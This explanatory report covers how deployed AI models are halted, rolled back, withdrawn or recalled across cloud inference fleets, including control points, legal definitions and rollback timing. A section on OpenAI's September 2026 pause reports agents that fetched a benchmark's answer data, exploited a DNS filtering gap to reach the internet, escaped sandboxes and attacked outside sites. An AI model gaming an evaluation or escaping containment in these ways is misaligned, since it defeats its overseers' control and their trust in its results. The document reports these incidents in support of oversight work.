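# Halting or rolling back a deployed AI model across global inference fleets

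## How one model is served from many places

A company that offers a large AI model to the public runs many copies of it in data centers on several continents, and other companies often run more copies by agreement with it. Halting the model means making all of those copies stop answering requests, and rolling it back means replacing them with an earlier version. Both have happened to widely used models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and customers worldwide lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models in June 2026. The difficulty of either step depends largely on where the copies are and who runs them.

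### From one file to a fleet

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The hardware consists of accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications at once. The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so the operator spreads the weights over a group of accelerators connected by fast links. Microsoft says that Claude on Azure runs on NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra systems connected by a high-speed InfiniBand network. A group that holds the weights in memory and receives requests is called a replica. Running a trained model is called inference, and all of a model's replicas, whoever operates them, make up its inference fleet.

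Cloud companies divide their capacity into regions, each a cluster of data centers in one area. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of these companies, has regions in Northern Virginia (code us-east-1), Ohio, and elsewhere around the world. Anthropic's customer guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 AWS regions from which customers can call Claude. Within a region, a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming work, sends each request to a replica with room for it. Other software starts extra replicas when demand rises and replaces those that fail. SecurityBrief reports that Google's cloud platform does all of this for Claude, and customers build no clusters of their own. A user cannot tell which replica wrote an answer, and the next message in the same conversation may well go to a different one.

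Customers request a model by name, which can be either a pinned version or an alias. A pinned version always refers to the same weights. An alias refers to whichever version the operator chooses, and the operator can change that version without any action by the customer. Customers use pinned versions, or snapshots, to keep performance and behavior consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the company's flagship model. The format of a name does not always show which kind it is. For Anthropic's older models, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, and in 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release. The newer name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format but is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* treats this as a common confusion and explains that, from the 4.6 generation on, each name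 refers to one fixed snapshot and an updated model gets a new name.

During a halt, an operator can move everyone who calls an alias to another version with a single change. Those who call a pinned version will get an error until they edit their own software, unless the operator breaks its promise not to put different weights behind that name. Restoring old weights may not restore the old behavior exactly, because Anthropic holds only the weights constant. It can change the systems around them: the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and replies) and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. Anthropic says an update to these systems is the most likely cause when a model with a stable name begins to behave differently.

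### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop's customer-service app uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shop buys access from a reseller, a service that passes requests on to models it does not host. When a customer types a question, the shop's server, which runs the app, adds instructions and sends everything to the reseller. Until then, only the shop controls the request and can refuse it by switching the feature off.

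The reseller's gateway checks the shop's key and credit, then chooses a channel, meaning a route to the model. The reseller can refuse the request or send it by another route, and some companies sell this rerouting as a service. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a sales page from the gateway company Opper, requests for the OpenAI model can take three independently monitored routes, and the gateway uses whichever is healthy. This normally spares customers an outage, but during a halt it could keep the model available. A gateway that mistakes a refusal on one route for a fault will try the next, so if a halt covered only two of the three routes, the shop might not notice it.

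In this case the gateway picks Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, and calls its address in us-east-1. AWS operates this entry point and checks the reseller's credentials, its account's permission to use the model, and whether it is within its quota. The default quota for Claude there is 2 million input tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a customer can ask for up to 5 million without further approval from Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has some say over the heaviest users, though AWS turns requests away. The reseller can also block its own calls by changing its account's permissions.

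Access checks can be specific to one model. When Fable 5 came out, AWS opened it to accounts gradually, and each account first had to agree to share its data with the model's provider. An operator that already controls which accounts may call a model has most of what it needs to block them all.

AWS then chooses a region. The reseller's request names a cross-region inference profile, a single identifier for the model together with a list of regions where the request may run. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* gives the example of a call from us-east-1 under the US profile for Sonnet 4.5, which can run in Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. The routing takes account of traffic, demand and resource use. AWS operates the routing and can refuse the request at this step too. The customer can also block the request, sometimes by accident. Many organizations have a policy that blocks regions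 they do not use, and AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns that the request will fail if the policy blocks any region on the profile's list, even if the others remain open. *Cross-Region Inference*, documentation from another gateway company, TrueFoundry, gives a similar warning about permissions that cover only the region of the call.

Profiles keep a model available through local failures, but also through local halts. If AWS shut down every Sonnet 4.5 replica in Ohio, this shop would notice no change, because its questions would go to Virginia or Oregon. A global profile widens the list to all of AWS's commercial regions. Customers have a reason to choose it because it costs about 10 percent less, according to AWS's published comparison. AWS can also add regions to a global profile over time, but it promises never to change the list for a geography such as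 the US or the EU.

In the chosen region, a load balancer sends the request to a replica, which AWS also operates. There a safety classifier may block the request or cut off the reply, as Fable 5's classifiers can for dangerous questions about cybersecurity and biology. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the customer pays nothing if the block comes before inference begins, but pays for the tokens already generated if it comes mid-reply. In both cases the caller's software receives the standard success code, with a field that marks the reply as a refusal, so a program that checks only for error codes would miss it. At launch AWS announced that Opus 4.8, an older model, would answer such questions instead, while Anthropic's guide to Bedrock leaves the switch to the customer's own software. Either way, the model that answers may not be the one the app requested.

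The answer then travels back through the reseller to the shop. Three companies have handled the exchange, and Anthropic is not one of them. Its staff have no access to the machines on which Bedrock runs Claude, so they could not have stopped this request on their own after the reseller sent it.

### Who runs the replicas on each channel

The simplest case is the developer's own apps and its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The developer runs the replicas for these services, regardless of who owns the data center.

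AWS sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the replicas, and through the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs them and AWS provides sign-in, access control and billing. Both were available when Fable 5 launched on June 9 (AWS, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, an AWS gateway creates an identity token for each caller and forwards it to Anthropic, so either company can reject a request. The platform's capacity is separate from that of Bedrock and of Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic tells customers they can fail over from one to another. For workspaces created before September 18, 2026, Anthropic may run inference outside AWS, so customers can't reliably tell from an AWS bill where a replica is.

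Google Cloud has the same division and labels it more plainly. In the "Google managed" version, Google runs the replicas and sets the quotas and the dates on which old models retire. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* notes that these dates can differ from those on Anthropic's own service. For models later than Claude Sonnet 4.6, customers of this version cannot choose a single region and must use an endpoint that covers the US, the EU or the whole world. In the "Anthropic managed" version, which Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes, customers use Anthropic's own platform, but they sign in with Google and pay Google, and the inference runs on Google's cloud.

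Microsoft Foundry, the model service on Azure, is an exception because who runs the inference depends on whose model it is. Microsoft runs it for OpenAI's models on Azure, as InfoQ (2026) explains, and Anthropic runs it for Claude. Customers can choose to have Claude on Azure's machines or Anthropic's, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists Anthropic as the operator under both options. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Azure's machines, so a customer who buys Fable 5 from Microsoft is using Anthropic's machines. Foundry also lets customers choose the name their software uses to call a deployment, so a company cannot rely on searching its code for "Fable 5" to find where it uses the model.

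Other models are served this way too. Bedrock also carries OpenAI's flagship, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* tells customers to use a cross-region profile to reach it at one of Bedrock's two endpoints. Resellers may sit in front of any of these services. They run no replicas of the models they resell, but they can redirect a lot of traffic.

Government customers mostly need a cloud with the right security approvals. Anthropic sends those that require FedRAMP High, a US federal standard for cloud services, or the Defense Department's levels IL4 and IL5 to Bedrock, so AWS is their operator too. In a private installation, an organization holds the weights and runs them on its own hardware, so it is its own operator. If the installation has no outside connection, neither the developer nor a cloud company can block use of the model.

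### The four stopping points

Someone can stop a model at four points along this chain: the entry point, the routing, the running process and the stored weights.

An operator checks credentials and model names at the entry point and can start refusing them there. The replicas stay loaded, so this is also the easiest measure to undo. But the operator has to block every entry point. On Bedrock alone, customers can call Fable 5 by its plain name or through a US, European or global profile, and the plain name works at two separate endpoints.

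An operator can use the routing (aliases, profiles and load balancers) to send requests elsewhere instead of refusing them, for example by moving an alias to an earlier version. Replicas that no longer receive requests sit idle but still work.

Ending the running process goes further, clearing the weights from the accelerators' memory and freeing the chips for other models. The software that replaces failed replicas will start new ones unless the operator first sets the target number to zero. A cloud company that owns the machines could also cut off their power or network, even where Anthropic operates the service on them.

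After these steps, the file is still in storage, and anyone with access to it can load it again. Deleting the file, or the key that decrypts it, prevents that operator from restarting the model, which also makes the deletion hard to reverse. Deletion does not affect copies that others hold.

The table shows who controls each point on each channel. The last column is partly inferred from the fact that an operator needs access to the weights to load them, regardless of any limits in its contract with the developer.

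| Channel | Entry point | Routing | Running process | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own apps and API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Amazon Bedrock (Claude) | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS (sign-in) and Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google managed (Claude) | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google (sign-in) and Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
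| Microsoft Foundry, Claude | Microsoft (sign-in) and Anthropic | Anthropic, behind Microsoft's endpoint | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Reseller | Reseller, then the channel it calls | Reseller (choice of channel), then that channel | Operator of that channel | Operator of that channel |
| Private installation | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

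## What halting, rolling back, withdrawing and recalling each mean

In June 2026, commentators used the phrase "kill switch" for a US government order that led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models. In September, newspapers wrote of a "pause" when OpenAI stopped part of its own research. Neither term makes clear which copies stopped, who lost access, or whether the model could come back. The actions an operator can take at the four stopping points differ in all of these respects, so a vague order for one may result in another.

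### What stops, for whom, and how to undo it

| Act | What stops | For whom | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a function | One ability, such as web browsing, or one kind of answer | All users or a chosen group | Changing a setting back |
| Suspending | All answers from the model | Users of the channels where the operator refuses requests | Accepting requests again |
| Rolling back | The current version, which an earlier one replaces | Users of the channels where the operator makes the change | Returning the newer version to service |
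| Unloading replicas | The running copies | Everyone those replicas served | Loading the weights again, on accelerators that may by then have other work |
| Deleting weights | Any restart from that copy | The operator that held it | Getting another copy, or training the model again |
| Recalling copies | Use of the weights by others who hold them | Those holders and their users | Handing out the weights again |

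Withdrawing a model makes it unavailable to users on one or more channels. If AWS suspended a Claude model on Bedrock while Anthropic kept serving it elsewhere, the model would be withdrawn from Bedrock but not completely halted. In a rollback, the operator withdraws one version and supplies another, so users still get answers.

An operator that suspends a model also has to decide what to do with responses already in progress. It can cut them off, or it can drain the replicas, which means letting each one finish its current requests while sending it no new ones. Draining means fewer broken responses for customers, but it is a poor choice if the responses are the danger.

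Deletion doesn't affect copies held by others, so a developer that deleted its own copy of the weights could get them back from a cloud partner. Recall is harder to define because the word comes from consumer goods. A holder can return a file and still keep a copy, which the owner of a recalled car can't do, so recalling weights means disabling or destroying copies. The developer also needs some evidence that the holders have done it.

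People also use "recall" more loosely. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed how to recall dangerous models from the market (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment Corrections*, 2023). If users reach a model only through its developer's API, the developer can do this by ending access, without any copies being returned.

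### Responses short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted developers to prepare measures short of shutting down the whole model. They describe five kinds of "deployment correction". A developer can block particular users or regions, as OpenAI once did with Italy, or serve only approved customers. It can limit use, for example by capping prompts per hour. It can restrict what the model does, by filtering its outputs or by ending customers' ability to fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). It can forbid certain applications or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. The fifth kind is to shut the model down.

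They grade the responses because customers come to depend on a model. A shutdown can break customers' applications and send them to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. A developer with no milder option may therefore be slow to act.

A milder measure is enough only if the developer can separate dangerous use from the rest. In one scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people then use the model's agents in a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the lower limit for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and lifts it again after several months. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters, and its model gives out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping access open for approved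 customers, but removes the model for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues use "shutdown" to cover four acts. Full market removal takes the model away from users, powering off disconnects the part of the data center where it runs, and decommissioning destroys the data, systems or equipment associated with it. A moratorium forbids redeployment until independent reviewers approve, which makes a stop harder to reverse but doesn't stop the model by itself. They point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which the company or its safety board could pause. After a pause in one of its trials, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries before it could continue. So a halt that is technically easy to undo may still last a long time.

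Rollback has no category of its own in this scheme. It appears mainly as an option to offer customers who need continued service, alongside ordinary software and human staff. The paper cautions that a developer may have to pull earlier versions too if it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem.

### Emergency withdrawal and planned retirement

Developers also take models out of service because newer ones have replaced them. The technical steps can be the same as in an emergency. In a planned retirement, though, the developer announces the date in advance so that customers have time to test a replacement, while in an emergency customers may first learn of the change from an error message.

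Early emergency withdrawals disrupted few people. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for customers to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite both cases, recommend that for models in use longer, contracts let the developer impose corrections and require fallback plans in advance.

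OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025 fits neither description well. TechRepublic's *Paid ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on August 7 and removed the menu that let users choose older models. No emergency prompted the change, yet subscribers lost a model that some had grown attached to and others had built into their work. After an outcry, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users the following week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever deprecated the model, meaning marked it for retirement. Customers whose software relies on a model may well care more about the length of notice than about the developer's reason for withdrawing it.

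### Where the definitions in use disagree

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal is any measure meant to keep an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has reached deployers, the organizations that use it.

An EU withdrawal therefore protects future customers but does not affect existing ones. If OpenAI refused all requests to a model from its present business customers, that would be closer to the Act's recall, because it disables something that deployers already have, though most people would call it a withdrawal. Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning the products that companies build around models. The market in question is the EU's, so a system withdrawn there could still be on sale in New York.

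California's SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "full shutdown". This meant stopping a model's training, its operation and the operation of its derivatives (models made from it by fine-tuning or similar changes), as far as the developer controlled them. It was broader than removal from the market because it included training and use inside the company. But it did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so a developer could have completed a full shutdown while other people were still running a leaked copy.

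*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and others for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a kill switch in terms of the incident rather than the model, as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that someone believes are contributing to a harmful event. The paper sorts such measures by intervention level, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has a range of possible actions and one or more owners, who have technical control and may not be the developer. At the network level, an owner can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center. The paper cautions that its levels only roughly match the layers of real AI technology.

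Blocking one attacker's address is a kill-switch action under CSET's definition, even though the model continues to serve everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues would class it as a restriction on a user, and it would not have counted as a shutdown under SB 1047. The definitions differ largely because they address different kinds of harm. The EU's terms come from product safety law, which deals with faulty goods on sale or already in use. CSET is concerned with an event in progress, which a ban on new sales would not stop.

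### Hard cases

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, is a restriction, because the same weights still answer each request even though the model may behave quite differently. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt shortly before the full rollback of April 2025. If an operator restores last week's prompt, it has rolled back only the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that training with human feedback can steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. A system prompt is even less reliable, because users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Changing it also has no effect on API customers who write their own system prompts.

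In the reverse case, a weaker model answers a request without the user's knowledge. The name on the screen stays the same but the weights change, so the original model has stopped for that request. If the operator diverts every request, it has withdrawn the model and supplied a fallback model. If it diverts only questions about biology, it has restricted a function. Failing to tell customers is a separate problem, because they have no reason to recheck work that needed the stronger model. O'Brien and colleagues make notifying customers part of carrying out any correction. Such switches became harder to notice in ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing a model for each query automatically.

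A third difficulty is that a developer may block its API while the weights remain on a partner's disks. The developer has then suspended the model on its own channel but has not recalled the weights. If the partner runs its own service, as AWS does with Bedrock, the model may still be available to the public. SB 1047's test of control doesn't clearly settle this case, because a developer may have a contractual right to order the partner to stop but no technical means of enforcing it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take care over partners that hold weights and to include them in the response plan.

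Blocking a model by name may not stop a derivative that a customer has fine-tuned and deployed under another name. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown included derivatives that the developer controlled, while O'Brien and colleagues list retracting fine-tuned versions as a separate measure from shutdown. An order that names only the parent model could therefore lead to a dispute over whether it covers derivatives, which its author can avoid by stating whether it does.

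Finally, a developer may close a model to the public and keep using it internally. That would meet the description of full market removal, but it would not have been a full shutdown under SB 1047. It might satisfy someone worried mainly about misuse by customers. It would do little to reassure someone worried about what the model does by itself, because a model can reach the outside world from a developer's own training system, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026.

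### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In a training task on September 20, an OpenAI agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It guessed that the task might come from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find information, and downloaded the benchmark's data and scoring script from the stored copy. It also found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot.

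OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. In tool use, the model writes a request, such as a search query or a piece of code, and a separate program carries it out. An operator can therefore end tool use by disabling that program while the replicas continue to answer questions in text. O'Brien and colleagues had listed such limits in 2023 as a restriction short of shutdown. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the phrase about tools also applies to training and evaluation, but the halt on inference covered only tool use.

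Before ending the halt, the company required further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and confirmation that the gap was closed. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "internal inference" on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that the paused inference was the company's own and that customers kept their tools. OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, so the halt was meant to be permanent for that model.

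The 11 days run from the incident on September 20, but the wider halt began later. The Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) that OpenAI decided on the wider halt on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Counted from that date, the wider halt lasted about six days.

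Most of the evidence that OpenAI met its own conditions comes from OpenAI. Its test agents escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company says it fixed the weaknesses they used. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, but they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

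OpenAI had already halted some of its work that summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It kept many training and evaluation workloads for its Astra model on hold until it had moved each one to an environment with stricter security, and it gave priority to safety and alignment research. A halt that ends one workload at a time has no single end date, so a company's announcement that a pause is over may not apply to every workload. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

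### The dispute over "kill switch"

The phrase "kill switch" has changed its meaning several times in a few years. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, used it for controls that two think tanks wanted chipmakers to build into their processors to support US export rules. He objected that the controls would be costly and would make users fear that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing. By June 2026 the phrase referred to a legal order. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and everyone lost access because the company could not check nationality on that scale.

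Businesses use "kill switch" for much smaller measures. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the examples of halting one agent until someone corrects its permissions and disabling an agent until staff restore its last good configuration. The second is close to a rollback.

The phrase "kill switch" is also misleading. "Switch" suggests a single device that one person can operate. No company has such a device for Claude, whose replicas have several operators. A legislator who pictures a switch may assume that the developer controls it and write a law that binds only the developer. "Kill" is misleading because a suspended model can return as soon as an operator accepts requests again, and privately held copies may never have stopped.

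Feldgoise and colleagues keep the phrase but describe the technology in much the same way. They argue that the right switch depends on the incident. Filtering an address or closing an account may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and more coordination among the people who control them. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

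An emergency shutdown can have many parts and still work. O'Brien and colleagues describe a nuclear reactor's protection system as an intricate network of sensors and protocols, yet it can shut the reactor down automatically. They also mention Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line call a stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes a suite of interconnected capabilities for AI rather than one device. It separates limits on training, inference and post-training (the further adjustment of a trained model), because limits on training come too late for a dangerous model that already exists.

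The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, it complains mainly about delay. A developer that notices a serious fault in another company's system may need hours or days to find the right people and persuade them to act. Operators could remove much of that delay by agreeing in advance who will answer the call and what each of them will switch off, without needing one device that stops all the systems.

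The events of June 2026 partly support this reply. One order removed users' access to two models worldwide, though it cut off far more people than it named. It also worked on models whose weights were held by a few known companies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their scheme because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable, and no agreement among cloud companies would change that.

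## Rolling back to an earlier version, and how long it takes

An operator has to keep answering requests while it rolls a model back, so it needs enough replicas of the earlier version to carry the whole load before the last replica of the current version stops. It can convert its existing fleet a few replicas at a time, or load the earlier version on spare hardware and move the traffic there. Either way, the time depends more on how much spare capacity the operator has and how cautiously it proceeds than on how fast a computer can copy a file.

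### Converting one replica

The operator first drains the replica, which means sending it no new requests and letting it finish the ones in progress. A short chat reply finishes in seconds, but a long piece of reasoning or code can take many minutes, so the operator may set a deadline and cut off any requests still running. The operator then ends the running process and starts a new one with the earlier weights.

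Copying the weights is only one part of that start. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed each stage in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The new process imports its software libraries and launches another process to control the accelerator. It builds the model's layers in the accelerator's memory and copies the weights into them. Next it compiles the model's code into instructions for the accelerator and does a trial run to measure how much memory it can set aside for users' requests. Finally it records the accelerator operations that produce one token, so it can replay them quickly. The steps after the copying are the warm-up, and the replica can't serve anyone until they are complete.

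Before real users reach the replica, the operator sends it test requests and checks that the answers make sense, arrive on time and come from the right version. If they do, the load balancer starts sending the replica user traffic again. A careful operator then monitors it before changing the next group. AWS calls this wait the "baking period" in *Use rolling deployments*, part of its guide to SageMaker, a service on which customers run their own models.

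### Replacing replicas in batches

An operator with little spare hardware can take only a small part of its fleet out of service at once. Let f be the share of replicas that may be offline at the same time, and t the time it takes to drain, load and warm one replica. The replicas in a batch change together, so each batch takes t, and the operator needs 1/f batches:

total time ≈ (1/f) × t

Rolling back ten thousand replicas takes no longer than rolling back a hundred if the operator can take the same fraction of each fleet out of service at a time.

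Suppose, for illustration, that t is 30 minutes. If 5 percent of the fleet may be offline at once, the operator needs 20 batches and 10 hours. If only 2 percent may be offline, it needs 50 batches and 25 hours. The table adds a few other hypothetical cases.

| Share offline at once (f) | t = 5 minutes | t = 30 minutes | t = 30 minutes, plus 1 hour of watching per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 hours 10 minutes | 25 hours | 75 hours |
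| 5% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| 20% | 25 minutes | 2.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |

How large f can be depends on how busy the fleet is. If replicas run at 85 percent of capacity during the day and answers become too slow above 90 percent, f can't be more than about 5.6 percent, because the remaining replicas have to handle all the requests and 0.85/(1 − f) must stay below 0.90. If the load falls to 45 percent at night, half the fleet can be offline. The same rollback would then take about nine hours during the day and one hour at night. An operator that can't wait for night can free capacity by capping the number of prompts per hour, one of the milder measures that O'Brien and colleagues recommended developers prepare.

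While the rollback proceeds in batches, some users get the faulty version and others get the earlier one. The share of requests that reach the faulty version falls steadily, so a 10-hour rollback sends it about as many requests as five more hours of full service would.

SageMaker uses a variant that never reduces capacity. According to AWS, it adds a batch of new machines, moves part of the traffic to them, monitors them for the baking period, and then removes a batch of old ones. The customer needs extra machines equal to about one batch, so f becomes the share of spare hardware and the arithmetic stays the same. Larger batches make the process faster but need more spare hardware. AWS recommends the method for large models and for accelerators that are "in high demand".

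SageMaker also limits how slowly a customer may proceed. According to AWS's *InferenceComponentRollingUpdatePolicy*, each batch must contain between 5 and 50 percent of the copies, the baking period can last up to an hour per batch, and the whole update can last up to eight hours. If each copy takes 30 minutes to replace, an update in 5 percent batches would need 20 batches and take ten hours, which is over the limit. The customer would need batches of at least 6.25 percent, even with no baking period.

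A rollback can also fail partway. AWS warns that if an update fails and the automatic rollback fails too, SageMaker keeps serving requests from a mix of old and new configurations until the customer starts another update. If the operator is rolling back for safety reasons, some users will still get the faulty version while others report that the old behavior has returned.

Operators of global fleets can run the batches in all regions in parallel, which keeps the total time at (1/f) × t. They can also finish one group of regions before starting the next, because a faulty rollback applied everywhere at once can take down the whole service. With four groups in sequence, the 10-hour rollback in the example would take 40 hours.

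### Moving traffic to a second fleet

If the operator has enough hardware to hold both versions at once, it does not have to roll back in batches. It loads the earlier version on a separate fleet, warms and tests it while the current version keeps serving, and then routes traffic to it. Engineers call this a blue/green deployment. Rerouting can take seconds because the replicas receiving the traffic are already warm.

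AWS's *Blue/Green Deployments* describes three ways to shift traffic from one fleet to another. An all-at-once shift moves every request in a single step, which is quickest but exposes all users to any fault in the new fleet. A canary shift moves a small portion of traffic first, so that a fault harms few users. A linear shift moves equal portions at set intervals, and both its duration and its cost grow with the number of steps. The case for moving everyone at once is stronger in a rollback than in an ordinary update, because the operator already knows that the current version is faulty and how the earlier one behaved. The remaining risk is that the earlier version's fleet can't carry the load.

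The method is expensive because the operator needs two full fleets throughout the change. When AWS introduced batch updates for one type of SageMaker endpoint, it advertised that customers would need few extra machines, "rather than requiring doubled instances as in the past" (*Amazon SageMaker Inference now supports rolling update for inference component endpoints*, 2025). A company that already uses most of its accelerators to serve customers can't easily double its fleet for its largest model.

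For a short time after an update, however, the operator may already have the second fleet. The old version stays loaded during the baking period, and traffic returns to it if an alarm goes off. After that period, the operator shuts down the old fleet and uses its chips for something else. An update is therefore easy to reverse if a fault appears within an hour, but if the fault takes three days to notice, the old fleet will probably be gone. According to AWS, SageMaker's default for undoing a batch update is to restore the old fleet's entire capacity at once. That is fast if machines are available, but the customer may have chosen to update in batches because it had too few spare machines.

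Pinned versions offer a partial solution. If some customers still call last month's snapshot by its pinned name, replicas of it are already running, and the operator can point an alias at them immediately. But the operator has sized that fleet for those customers. It would have to enlarge the fleet before adding a consumer app's traffic, probably by converting replicas of the current version in batches. In practice, operators therefore often combine switching an alias with converting replicas.

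### How much time faster loading would save

A model with 1 TB of weights is large but not unusual. A replica that reads the weights from storage at 10 GB per second needs 100 seconds. In the illustrative rollback with 20 batches, reading the weights takes 20 × 100 seconds, or about 33 minutes of the ten hours. If the operator could take 10 percent of the fleet offline at a time rather than 5, the rollback would take five hours less.

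Recent measurements suggest that 100 seconds is about right for ordinary software. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an 805 GB open-weight model, onto four GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator). Using the standard loading program, and reading from disk with nothing cached in memory, this took 117 seconds, an effective 7 GB per second. Most of that delay came from the software. Loading still took 67 seconds when the file was already in the computer's main memory, although the connection to each GPU could have carried its share in 1.2 seconds. The standard program moves the weights in tens of thousands of separate pieces, and each adds overhead.

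Zhu and colleagues arranged the weights as one continuous block, and the load time fell to 2.1 seconds. This excludes reading the weights from disk, which took about a minute and ran in the background while other software started. Copying from a GPU that already held the model was faster, taking about 0.3 seconds to make eight copies at once. They did this by passing the data along a chain, with each machine copying from its neighbor. When all eight copied from the same source, each got about a seventh of the speed. An operator could use such a chain in a rollback, reading the old weights from disk once per rack and copying them from machine to machine, but the tests used only nine machines in a single rack.

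Even when copying is fast, the rest of the startup takes time. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular models took about 50 seconds from launch until they could answer if they had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), 160 seconds at around 70 billion, and 300 seconds above 400 billion. Five minutes for a very large model is well under the illustrative half hour, but it doesn't include draining or health checks.

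Which part of startup takes longest is less clear. Kim and colleagues found that loading weights took only 5 to 11 percent of the time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, loading took 6.9 of 74 seconds, while compiling took 24. Yuan and colleagues found that loading took longest. For a model with 30 billion parameters, building the model and reading in its weights took 58 of 107 seconds. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Kim and colleagues tested models of at most 14 billion parameters on servers that had never run them and so had to compile from scratch. Yuan and colleagues used larger models and let the servers reuse code compiled earlier.

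A server that ran the previous version last week is closer to the conditions in Yuan's tests, since it may still have the compiled code on its disk. Kim and colleagues showed that servers can also share compiled code and measurements. When one server published them to a common memory pool, a second server that had never run the model started in 11 to 21 seconds instead of 57 to 85. The shared data, excluding the weights, came to a few dozen megabytes.

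Yuan and colleagues also tested replacing one model with another on the same GPUs, the case most like a rollback. Ordinary software shuts down the old model completely before starting the new one. Much of the new model's preparation doesn't need the GPU, so their program does that work while the old model is still answering, then waits only for the old model to release its memory. This made the interruption in service between a fifth and a twelfth as long as with vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. One pair they tested was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which have the same design but different training, as successive versions of a commercial model may too.

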